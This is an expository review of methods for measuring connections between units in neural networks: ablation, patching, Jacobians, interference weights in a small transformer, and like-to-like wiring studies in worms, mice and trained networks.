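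Two features can easily pass the 0.9 correlation threshold on a prompt of a few dozen tokens. If "China" appears once and both features are active only on that token, their correlation is exactly 1, whether or not either affects the other. The links alone are therefore weak evidence that a component works as a unit.

Deng and colleagues ablated each component and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Usually only two or three components per prompt had much effect. They then tried to steer the model by ablating the component for something in the prompt and amplifying the component for something else. When they replaced China with Nigeria this way, the model answered a question about China's language with "English", at a probability of 71%.

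They called China a concept and "capital city of" a relation, and tried changing each alone and both together. The table gives the average success rates.

| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

On the country task, using only the most influential feature from each component gave 83%, 83% and 75%, so the other features in each component do contribute. Ablating the country components left the model's accuracy at 100% on verbs and 93% on translation. The verb components were less specific, since ablating them reduced accuracy on country facts to 73%.

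Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, while the components for relations were mostly in later layers. Deng and colleagues chose and combined components by hand, using different rules for different tasks, because the published descriptions of the features were unreliable. None of the components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

These interventions are good evidence that the country components affect the answer, but they don't test the links inside a component. To test those links, Deng and colleagues would have had to change one feature and see whether its neighbour in the next layer changed too.

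### Ablation and activation patching

To measure the effective connectivity from one unit to another, a researcher runs the model on a text, sets the first unit's activation to a new value, and recomputes everything that comes after it. The effect of unit $s$ on unit $t$ is

$$\Delta_{s \to t} = a_t\big(a_s \text{ set to } a'\big) - a_t\big(a_s \text{ unchanged}\big)$$

The result depends on the new value $a'$. In zero ablation it is 0, which makes sense for a feature that is off on most tokens. But a neuron whose activation is usually near 5 may never be 0 in normal use, and the later layers' response to such an unusual value may reveal little about the neuron's ordinary role. Many researchers therefore set the activation to its average instead.

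In activation patching, $a'$ is the value that the same unit had on a different text. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of China and another for the capital of Nigeria. The researcher runs the model on the China prompt, but replaces a unit's activation at the word "China" with its activation at "Nigeria" in the other prompt. If "Abuja" becomes more likely, the unit carries some information about which country the prompt is about. A unit that only detects that the prompt asks for a capital has much the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes little. Dumas and colleagues (2025), cited by Deng and colleagues, used activation patching to show that some concepts have the same representation in different languages, and that researchers can change the concept and the language of a translation independently.

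Patching and ablation both measure the total effect of $s$ on $t$, along every path between them. To measure only the direct effect, a researcher has to hold the units in between at their original values. Changing one unit at a time can also miss an influence. If either of two units is enough to keep a third switched on, ablating just one of them leaves the third on.

### Local sensitivity and the Jacobian

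Ablation and patching make a change of definite size. The Jacobian, which Shabalin and Piotrowski used to compare transcoders with MLP layers, instead gives the response of $t$ to a very small change in $s$, as a derivative:

$$J_{ts} = \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

Computing derivatives is faster than intervening on units one at a time. One backward pass, the same kind of calculation that computes gradients in training, gives the derivative of one unit's activation with respect to the activation of every earlier unit. Intervening would take a separate run for each earlier unit.

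A derivative can be a poor guide to larger changes. Suppose A feeds C with weight 3, and D stays at zero until C passes 10, after which D equals C − 10. When A is 2, C is 6 and D is 0, so the derivative of D with respect to A is 0. Ablating A also does nothing. But patching in A's value of 5 from another text raises C to 15 and D to 5. When A is 4, C is 12, D is 2 and the derivative is 3. Extrapolating from that derivative, setting A to zero should lower D by 12, but D can only fall by 2.

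The Jacobian also shows how influence relates to wiring. Suppose the attention patterns and normalisation are fixed, and $s$ can reach $t$ either directly or through one unit $m$ in between. Then

$$J_{ts} = f'_t\,\big(V_{s \to t} + V_{m \to t}\, f'_m\, V_{s \to m}\big)$$

where each $V$ is a virtual weight and $f'$ is the slope of a unit's nonlinearity at its current input. If the direct weight is 1, the weights through $m$ are 2 and −1, and every slope is 1, the total is 1 − 2 = −1. On a text where $m$ is switched off, its slope is 0 and the total is 1. The sign of the influence reverses from one text to the next, although none of the weights has changed.

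*Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues, 2017) derives a similar formula for brain circuits in which experimenters record only some of the neurons. To a good approximation, the measured interaction between two recorded neurons is their true interaction plus a contribution from every path through unrecorded neurons. Each contribution is the product of the link strengths along the path and the sensitivities of the neurons on it, with an extra factor for how a neuron's own past firing affects it.

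In one of their examples, a neuron excites a second neuron and also a third, which inhibits the second. If the third is not recorded, the first seems to excite the second briefly and then inhibit it, even though its synapse onto the second is only excitatory. They also describe two different circuits that produce nearly identical interactions, so even perfect measurements of the recorded neurons would not show which circuit was present. A researcher who leaves some units of an artificial network out of an analysis has the same problem.

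### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

The roundworm *C. elegans* is one of the few animals in which scientists can compare a complete wiring diagram with measurements of how neurons influence each other across much of the nervous system. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues bred worms whose neurons respond to light, glow when active, and carry coloured markers that identify each cell. They held each worm still but awake, activated one neuron every 30 seconds with a pulse of light lasting 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and recorded the other neurons in the head. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all the pairs in the head.

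Of these pairs, 1,310 (6%) met their strict criteria for a connection. The true number is probably higher, because many pairs fell between the criteria for "connected" and "not connected". Randi and colleagues call these connections functional, but note that they are effective connections, since a signal may have reached the second neuron by any route. The shortest route through the known wiring averaged 2.1 steps.

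The wiring predicted influence to some extent. Pairs with a direct synaptic connection were more likely to pass the test, and the likelihood fell as the shortest route between the two neurons grew longer. Yet a large fraction of directly wired pairs met the criteria for having no functional connection.

That comparison is an incomplete test of the wiring because a synapse count covers only the direct path. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole circuit, taking connection strengths from the connectome and signs (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression, and activated each simulated neuron in turn. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But across all pairs, $R^2$ was below zero, so the simulation predicted response sizes less well than the average response would have. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding connections,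 improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

Some of the gap comes from signals that don't pass through synapses. Neurons also release chemicals that diffuse through the surrounding fluid to other cells, and a connectome doesn't show this. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this release. The mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the anatomy better, though still poorly. RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing synapses, strongly affected several cells in normal worms, but those responses were weaker or absent in the mutants.

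To find pairs that communicate only in this way, Randi and colleagues looked for connections present in normal worms and reliably absent in the mutants. They found 53, about 4% of the 1,310. They consider this a lower bound, since the test misses pairs that also communicate through synapses and pairs with too little data. The mutants' poor agreement with anatomy suggests that other causes matter too. Connection strengths and signs are hard to read from anatomy, and the simulation may have had the wrong timescales or nonlinearities. The worms' responses to the same stimulation also varied between trials, sometimes in sign.

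Most of these problems don't arise in a transformer, but indirect paths and nonlinearities do, so direct weights alone aren't enough to determine how much one unit influences another.

Randi and colleagues also tested which measurements best predicted the correlations between neurons' activity in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts predicted them poorly, the simulation somewhat better, and a model based on the measured responses best. That model's predictions improved markedly when the researchers drove a particular set of six neurons in it instead of all of them.

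## Separating working weights from interference

Features in superposition have overlapping directions, so two of them can have a large virtual weight between them even if the model never uses the connection. Researchers call a virtual weight between interpretable units an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. A better dictionary can't remove interference by itself, because even perfect features would overlap in the residual stream.

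### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to copy three features through a layer with only two dimensions. The best it can do is spread their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \big(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\big), \qquad d_3 = \big(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\big)$$

Each output reads the direction that its own feature writes, then applies a ReLU. The virtual weights are

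$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 1s on the diagonal do the copying. The other six entries are all −0.5, although copying requires no connection between different features.

If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the three outputs receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, so the outputs match the features exactly and the extra links have no effect. If the first two features are both 1, each of their outputs receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half of what it should be. If the first feature is 1 and the second is 0.4, the second output receives 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into zero.

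On a wiring diagram this looks like mutual inhibition, which in a brain circuit might serve to select one option out of several. Here it is only a side effect of storing three features in two dimensions. It persists through training when features are rare. If each feature is active on 2% of inputs, independently of the others, a given pair is active together on only 0.04%, so the benefit of storing a third feature outweighs the occasional error.

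In a language model, the overlaps are smaller, but there are far more of them. Two random directions in a 256-dimensional stream typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.06, and each feature overlaps with thousands of others.

### Reweighting connections by co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem in their 18-layer research model. They listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the features those weights connected it to were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

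To filter the list, they used the fact that a connection does nothing while its source is inactive. They multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the source $s$ is active when the target $t$ is also active. The result is the expected residual attribution, or ERA, which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed:

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{s \to t} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\; V_{s \to t}$$

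The indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 on tokens where the target is active and 0 elsewhere. Because weak activations are often polysemantic, Ameisen and colleagues preferred a version that gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{s \to t}$$

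Suppose a feature has a virtual weight of 4 to feature X and 1 to feature Y. If it is never active on the same token as X, its connection to X has a TWERA of 0. If its activation averages 2 when Y is active, its connection to Y has a TWERA of 2 and now ranks higher. When Ameisen and colleagues reordered the game feature's connections this way, many more of the top-ranked ones made sense. Connections to another game-name feature and one for Ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many to unrelated features dropped out.

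However, some extremely small virtual weights also rose to the top, so the ranking can depend more on co-activation than on the weights. Two features may be active together only because they respond to the same words. *Circuit Insights* (2025) similarly objects that TWERA is no longer purely weight-based, because it depends on the dataset used to measure co-activation. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If a strong negative weight keeps its target off whenever the source is active, the two never co-activate and the connection scores 0, even though the inhibition is fully effective.

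To see how common unused connections are, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from the same model and checked all their connections on about 150 million tokens. The smallest weights very often joined features that were never active together, and so did a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile. They consider this suggestive of interference but not proof, since the features in a pair might be active together on text outside the sample.

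In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, researchers reduced interference by studying fewer features. They ran 10,000 addition prompts, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features that were active on at least 10 prompts. Most of the remaining virtual weights were interpretable. For example, features for the two numbers feed a "lookup table" feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which directly promotes answers ending in 5. The method needs a narrow task whose relevant features researchers can list, so it gives a readable diagram of addition but not of the whole model.

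### Toy networks with known wiring

Whether a connection "makes sense" is a matter of judgement. A stricter test requires a network in which researchers already know which connections should exist. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) built such networks in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, which they describe as a very preliminary note.

Their first network copies 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. They trained it twice from different random starting points. The weights that copy the features were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

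Interference would be only a minor nuisance if it were always weaker than the real connections, because researchers could ignore small weights. In language models the two kinds overlap in size, so Olah and colleagues built a second network to reproduce this. It learns to imitate

$$y = \text{ReLU}(A x + v)$$

where $A$ is a fixed matrix connecting 128 inputs to 128 outputs and every entry of $v$ is −0.1. The features fall into 8 blocks of 16, and within a block each possible connection exists with probability 0.1. That makes about 205 real connections out of 16,384 possible ones. The network has to squeeze all 128 features through 16 dimensions, and in the resulting virtual weights, real connections and interference are strongly mixed.

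Olah and colleagues give two definitions of interference. One is the observed weight minus the ideal one, so if the ideal weight is 0.8 and the observed weight is 0.6, the interference is −0.2. The other classifies each weight as a whole by removing it and measuring the change in the loss (the error that training minimises). If removing the 0.6 weight increases the loss, that weight counts as real.

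They used the second definition to judge several rankings that take little compute: the size of the virtual weight, ERA, TWERA, and how often the two features are active together. The rankings looked more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit to the loss they kept than by how many of the real weights they found. Benefit to the loss is probably the better criterion, since some real weights matter much more than others.

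In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) replicated the second network but kept the weights leading into the 16 dimensions frozen, because this reproduced the original behaviour most reliably. They then tested two more ways of ranking the virtual weights. The first, expected gradients, averages the slope of the loss at random points between removing a weight and leaving it intact. The second, their own method, learns a score for every weight. At each training step it picks a random number $k$, approximately keeps the $k$ highest-scoring weights, suppresses the others, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. Both methods found the known connections far better than weight size, ERA or TWERA did.

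Arora and colleagues also object to judging weights one at a time. Suppose two sources are always active together and contribute 3 and −3 to the same output. Removing either weight alone has a large effect, but removing both has none. They therefore kept the top $k$ weights, set all the others to zero, and measured the loss for many values of $k$. The learned ranking gave the best results. With some of the interference gone, the network performed better than it did with all its weights.

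### A transformer expanded into 331 million connections

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a transformer trained on real text. They made the model very small so that they could use the most accurate measurements. It has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters in total. It has no normalisation, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices, apart from the attention patterns and the MLP.

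They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added the transcoder's error back in, so that the expanded model reproduces the original's output exactly. Then they computed every virtual weight. The 5,120 inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and the outputs are the logits, the scores that softmax turns into next-token probabilities. The connections fall into six families, and these numbers determine the size of each.

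| Family | What it connects | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → logits | the current token or position, directly to each possible next token | 21.0 million |
| Tokens → features | the current token or position, to transcoder features | 21.0 million |
| Features → logits | transcoder features, to each possible next token | 16.8 million |
| Tokens → OV → logits | tokens and positions that a head copies from, to each possible next token | 83.9 million |
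| Tokens → OV → features | tokens and positions that a head copies from, to transcoder features | 83.9 million |
| QK | pairs of tokens or positions, setting where each head attends | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. One advantage of this set-up is that tokens and logits need no dictionary, so badly chosen features can't cause a misleading connection between two tokens.

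### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each virtual weight. *Effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's predictions, and *helpfulness* is how much it improves them.

Let $a$ be the vector of amounts that a weight contributes to the logits on a given token, and let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the next token. Effectiveness is

$$\text{fisher}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[a^{\top} F a\big], \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}$$

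where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits. The formula approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions with and without the weight. The unit is the nat, which is also the unit of the loss.

For a weight $w$ that feeds a single logit $j$ from a source with activation $s$, the formula reduces to

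$$\text{fisher}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

Suppose $w$ is 2 and the source is active at a value of 1 on 1% of tokens. If the target token has a probability of 0.5 when the source is active, the effectiveness is ½ × 4 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.005. If its probability is only 0.0001, the same weight has an effectiveness of about 0.000002, some 2,500 times less, because raising the score of a token that the rest of the model already makes very unlikely changes the output almost not at all.

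Helpfulness is the average change in loss when a researcher removes the weight:

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{without } w} - L_{\text{with } w}\big]$$

A positive value means the model predicts worse without the weight. For weights that feed the logits, there is an exact formula for the change on a single token:

$$\Delta L = \log\big(1 - p_j (1 - e^{-sw})\big) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct next token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

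With $sw$ = 2 and $p_j$ = 0.5, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.43 nats when $j$ is correct and lowers it by 0.57 when it isn't. A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and its average effect is usually close to zero, so researchers need a lot of text to find out whether that average is positive or negative.

### From "IN" to "utions"

One of the model's successes is predicting "E" after the token "IN" to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE. No single path through the model gives "E" the highest score. The top-scoring token is " Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path, but "E" scores fairly high on all three.

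The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. By the formula above, a positive weight to a token that is never correct when the weight is active can only raise the loss. If training had set this virtual weight directly, there would have been no reason to make it large. Turner and colleagues believe this is the first demonstration of an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the loss.

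The harm is slight, because other paths already make "utions" very unlikely. The weight to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" fell from the top of the list, and "T" ranked first and "E" second. The other leading tokens were also upper-case, as expected, since "IN" mostly appears in text written in capitals.

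Sorting by effectiveness matters less for some features, such as one that responds to Chinese text. Its largest virtual weights already point to tokens that begin Chinese characters, and these connections are helpful. A different feature responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, yet its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting moved the Arabic tokens down, but some of the most harmful weights stayed near the top, among the helpful ones.

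The most instructive case is a feature that is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in repeated blocks of computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but the direct input and the input through attention almost exactly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. The size of these inputs is therefore weak evidence that the feature tracks position. The line-break token has a small weight, and spaces and similar tokens have strongly negative weights.

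The effective weights better explain why the feature is active only on line breaks. Attention to nearby code supplies similar amounts of input on line breaks and on other blank tokens, but negative weights block the feature on the other blank tokens. A researcher who looked only for the strongest positive inputs would have missed the role of these negative weights.

### How much of the wiring can go

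Across the model, helpful and harmful virtual weights occur at every size, so no size cut-off separates them. High effectiveness is a better sign that a weight is helpful. Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, oversampling the extremes of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training puts more pressure on a harmful weight that strongly affects predictions than on one whose effect barely reaches the output.

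They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

An increase of 0.01 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability on average, and an increase of 0.07 means about 7% less. Removing the smallest virtual weights first did much more damage at every level. But keeping 15% of the 331 million connections still leaves about 50 million, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly the original number of parameters, the model performed much worse.

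A better ranking would probably not help enough. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, each measured over a billion tokens, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness. Some of those means are too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but the clearly helpful weights alone make up tens of percent of the sample. The model is therefore still dense in this basis, which uses tokens, positions and features as units.

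How serious that is depends on how much helpfulness a researcher is willing to lose. Turner and colleagues added up the positive helpfulness values in the sample and estimate that the top 2.43% of weights would account for 90% of the total, and the top 13.6% for 99%. In the whole model, those shares are about 8 million and 45 million weights. Reducing the model to eight million readable connections would be a large but perhaps worthwhile reduction. But the estimate assumes that the effects of individual weights add up, which may not hold when researchers remove hundreds of millions together.

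### Ranking weights before reading them

The practical rule for reading a wiring diagram is to rank the connections by their measured effect on data before trying to interpret them. Otherwise a researcher may invent a reason for a connection like the one from "IN" to "utions".

Helpfulness is the most direct measure, but calculating it requires too much computation for a large model. The earlier formula covers only weights that feed the logits. For a weight inside the model, a researcher must remove it, run the rest of the model again, and repeat this over enough text to get a reliable average. The number of weights also grows with the square of the number of features. Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which form about 450 trillion pairs.

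Effectiveness takes less compute to estimate, and Turner and colleagues did so for all 331 million weights in a single pass over about 537 million tokens. In the formula for weights that feed the logits, the expectation doesn't contain $w$, so they could accumulate it for every source and target at once and multiply by $w^2/2$ at the end. But they don't expect effectiveness to scale well either for weights inside a large model. They found ERA-like measures quite similar to effectiveness and suggest developing low-compute measures of that kind. A sensible compromise is to rank connections with a low-compute measure and check a small number of important ones by removing them, which Olah and colleagues think is feasible even in real models.

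Any such ranking depends on the text used to compute it. A connection with no effect on ordinary text might still matter on an unusual prompt, and interference weights are real connections that can change the model's output. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues suspect that alignment research can mostly ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced and think the claim deserves serious scrutiny. For a safety check, it would be unwise to delete the low-ranked connections and assume that the rest describe the model on every input.

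Researchers can also try to prevent interference while training the dictionary. In *Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders*, Drori (2025) trained transcoders for Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model, together with a mask that switches each virtual weight on or off, and penalized the number left on. In one version, features had a median of about 100 connections, and both the features and the connections were often interpretable. But many features stopped activating, reconstruction was poor, and storing the masks took too much memory for large models. Drori doubts that the results gave much more insight than reading the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries.

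Turner and colleagues think the basis is a bigger obstacle than the ranking. The same model can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another. For example, if its computation depends on whether a token ends a word, one connection between "tokens that end words" and "tokens that begin words" could replace a huge number of connections between individual tokens. Parameter decomposition, which splits the weight matrices into simple pieces, is one way to search for such units. However, the pieces still interact through the residual stream and will have interference weights too.

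## Testing whether connected units do similar things

Ranking connections by their effect on predictions shows which ones matter, but it doesn't show what kinds of units they join. Neuroscientists have long hypothesized that cells with similar responses tend to connect to each other, an idea often summed up as "neurons that fire together, wire together". They call this tendency like-to-like wiring. Testing it takes only two numbers per pair of units, how alike they are and how strongly they are connected.

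### Like-to-like wiring in mouse visual cortex

Earlier experiments had found like-to-like wiring in the mouse, but mostly within a single layer of primary visual cortex (V1). In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used the MICrONS dataset to test for it across layers and between V1 and neighbouring visual areas.

The researchers first needed a good measure of what each neuron responds to, but the mouse had seen too few repeated clips to provide one. They trained a neural network, which they call a digital twin, to predict the neurons' responses to any video. Most of this network is a shared core that extracts features of moving images. They trained the core on recordings from eight mice and froze it. They then fitted each MICrONS neuron with a position in the visual field and 512 weights for the features at that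 position.

This design separates what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Ding and colleagues measured feature similarity as the cosine similarity between two neurons' sets of 512 weights, and difference in location as the angle between their positions in the visual field, as seen from the mouse's eye. They measured overall similarity as the signal correlation, which is the correlation between the two neurons' predicted responses when the twin was run on 250 new ten-second clips. In other mice, signal correlations from a twin were closer to those from a long benchmark recording than correlations measured directly from six clips were.

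For the wiring, they used 148 neurons whose axons people had proofread, and 4,811 neurons that receive synapses from them and also had activity recordings. Simply comparing connected pairs with unconnected ones would be misleading, because neighbouring cells may respond alike and also have more chances to connect. So for each of the 148 neurons, they compared three groups:

- cells that it forms a synapse with
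- cells whose dendrites come within 5 micrometres of its axon, but with no synapse
- cells in the same region whose dendrites never come that close

Signal correlations were highest in the first group and lowest in the third. Axons therefore tend to run near the dendrites of similar cells and, among the cells they run near, are more likely to form synapses with the more similar ones. The pattern held within V1, within the other areas, and in both directions between them.

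Analysing features and location separately showed that axons ran further alongside the dendrites of cells with similar features, and also of cells with nearby locations. But where an axon and a dendrite came close, only feature similarity was associated with more synapses per millimetre. Nearby locations either made no difference or were associated with fewer synapses.

Orientation preference is an exception that shows why the controls matter. Older studies had found that connected cells in the upper layers of V1 prefer edges of similar orientation. Connected pairs in MICrONS also preferred similar orientations, but so did unconnected pairs, so orientation had no detectable effect on which cells connected. Ding and colleagues think this patch of cortex happens to favour certain orientations.

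Like-to-like wiring is also a weak tendency. Within V1, there are about 1.1 synapses for every millimetre that axons and dendrites run close together, so most cells that could connect don't. Connected pairs with larger synapses had more similar responses, but the correlation was 0.032, so synapse size accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in similarity.

All the wiring data come from one mouse, and they are incomplete. Even on the most thoroughly proofread axons, proofreaders typically could not trace 43% of the branch ends. Some pairs in the unconnected groups are therefore probably connected, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

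### Cells that share an input

If like-to-like wiring were the only rule, two targets of the same neuron would resemble each other only because each resembles that neuron. For example, if the neuron responds to vertical edges and to upward motion, one target might share only its response to edges and another only its response to motion, so the two targets could have little in common.

To test whether real targets are more alike than that, Ding and colleagues calculated the average similarity among the targets of each source neuron $i$:

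$$\rho(i) = \frac{\sum_{j \neq k} S_{jk}\, N_{ij}\, N_{ik}}{\sum_{j \neq k} N_{ij}\, N_{ik}}$$

Here $S_{jk}$ is the signal correlation between cells $j$ and $k$, and $N_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $i$ to $j$. The researchers then repeated the calculation with synapse counts from a statistical model whose only input was how similar each target was to its source.

Connections can run within V1, within the other areas, from V1 to the other areas, or from the other areas to V1. In three of these four cases, the real targets were more alike than the model predicted. Something beyond pairwise similarity therefore shapes the wiring, although this statistic doesn't identify what.

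### The same rules in a trained network

To study what such wiring might be for, Ding and colleagues used a recurrent network trained to recognise handwritten digits. In a recurrent network, units feed back into one another over a series of time steps. This one had 1,000 hidden units and ran for 20 steps on each image. The researchers counted two units as connected if the weight between them was above 0.01, a threshold that the top 35% of weights exceeded.

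Training made connected units more alike, by about as much as in the mouse. Units that shared an input also became more alike than the pairwise rule predicts. The training method does not directly reward like-to-like wiring, so both patterns arose from learning the task.

The researchers then deleted connections with weights above 0.01 between units whose signal correlation was above 0.2. About 10.5% of all weights met both conditions. Deleting some of these reduced accuracy more than deleting randomly chosen connections of equal strength. The overall findings were similar with pictures of clothing instead of digits, and with fourfold changes to the number of units, the number of time steps and the training batch size.

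Ding and colleagues suggest that like-to-like connections push the network towards similar states when it processes similar images. That would be useful for classification, but the ablation doesn't show that it happens. Suppose a unit loses ten inputs that each contribute either 0.1 or −0.1. If all ten sources rise and fall with the unit, the deletion changes its input by 1, always weakening its response. If the sources are unrelated, their contributions partly cancel and the typical change is about 0.3. Like-to-like connections could therefore matter more just because their effects add up. A stricter control would match the random deletions to the like-to-like deletions on the total input removed, as well as on the strength of each weight.

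The result shows that this network relies on such connections. It is weaker evidence that the mouse does too, because two systems can share a wiring statistic and use the wiring differently.

### Different circuits with similar pairwise statistics

A simulation of mouse V1 shows that the pairwise statistic can reveal little about computation. *Specific excitatory connectivity for feature integration in mouse primary visual cortex* (Muir, Molina-Luna and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of wiring the excitatory cells. In the first, cells connect mainly to others that prefer the same orientation. In the second, called feature binding, most connections follow that rule, but small groups also link cells that prefer different orientations. Both schemes produce a weak preference for similar cells when averaged over many pairs.

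The feature-binding and strictly like-to-like simulations respond differently when two striped patterns overlap to form a plaid. Recordings from eight mice showed that many neurons respond more strongly to plaids than to single patterns, and often only to particular combinations. Only the feature-binding simulation reproduced this. Muir and colleagues also looked at 75 pairs of neurons that an earlier experiment had shown to be connected, and found that more than 20% of the connections joined cells that prefer perpendicular stripes. Reporting only that similar cells tend to connect would leave out the connections that explain the plaid responses.

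### The test in a transformer

In a transformer, any later unit can read what an earlier one writes, so there is no counterpart to an axon passing near a dendrite. Almost no pairs of units have a weight of exactly zero between them, either. Researchers can still test whether connected units do similar things, but they need different controls.

The obvious similarity measure is the correlation between two units' activations over a set of texts. This is partly circular because if $s$ feeds $t$ with a positive weight, activity in $s$ raises $t$, which makes the two correlated. To reduce this effect, a researcher can subtract the direct contribution of $s$ from the input to $t$ on every token, reapply the nonlinearity, and correlate $s$ with the result. This does not remove any influence $s$ has on $t$ through other units.

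The wiring measure should be the plain virtual weight, or the same number divided by the lengths of the two vectors. ERA and TWERA already contain co-activation, so testing whether they go with co-activation would prove nothing. For attention heads, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses a coupling coefficient that extends a measure from Elhage and colleagues to any pair of components:

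$$C = \frac{\lVert R\,W \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

Here $W$ is the matrix one component uses to write to the residual stream, $R$ is the matrix the other uses to read from it, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For two neurons, $C$ is the absolute cosine similarity between one neuron's write vector and the other's read vector.

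If the directions were random, $C^2$ would average exactly $1/d$ in a $d$-dimensional stream. In the models Wang mapped, 70% to 89% of head pairs were far above or below that level. Random directions are therefore a weak baseline, and a large difference from it doesn't identify the connections that matter.

Matched controls should have the same source as the connected pairs, sit in the same target layer, and be active about equally often. Frequency matters because it limits correlation. If one feature is active on 10% of tokens and another on 1%, and each is either on or off, their correlation can't exceed 0.30.

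In this invented example, a source feature is active on 10% of tokens, and eight features in a later layer are possible targets. Three of them have a virtual weight above 0.5 and count as connected.

| Target | Active on | Virtual weight | Correlation with source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| B | 10% | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| C | 10% | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| D | 10% | 0.0 | 0.36 |
| E | 1% | 0.7 | 0.14 |
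| F | 1% | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| G | 1% | 0.0 | 0.06 |
| H | 1% | −0.1 | 0.08 |

The average correlation is 0.35 for the connected targets and 0.20 for the others, a gap of about 0.14 before rounding. But two of the three connected targets are common features, compared with two of the five others. Among common features, the average is 0.45 for connected targets and 0.39 for the others; among rare features, the averages are 0.14 and 0.08. The gap is 0.06 in both groups, so frequency accounts for more than half of the original difference.

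A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a gap that large. The researcher reassigns the "connected" labels at random within each frequency group and recalculates the average gap. There are six ways to choose two of the four common features and four ways to choose one of the four rare ones, making 24 arrangements. Two of them, including the real one, give an average gap of at least 0.06, so the p-value is 2/24, or about 0.08, and one source feature is not enough to establish whether connected features do similar things.

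A real test would cover thousands of sources and use a random sample of shuffles. Each shuffle should swap whole target features, using the same swap for every source, because pairs that share a feature are not independent. Negative weights need a separate test, because otherwise the weights that keep Turner and colleagues' line-break feature off on other blank tokens would count as missing connections.

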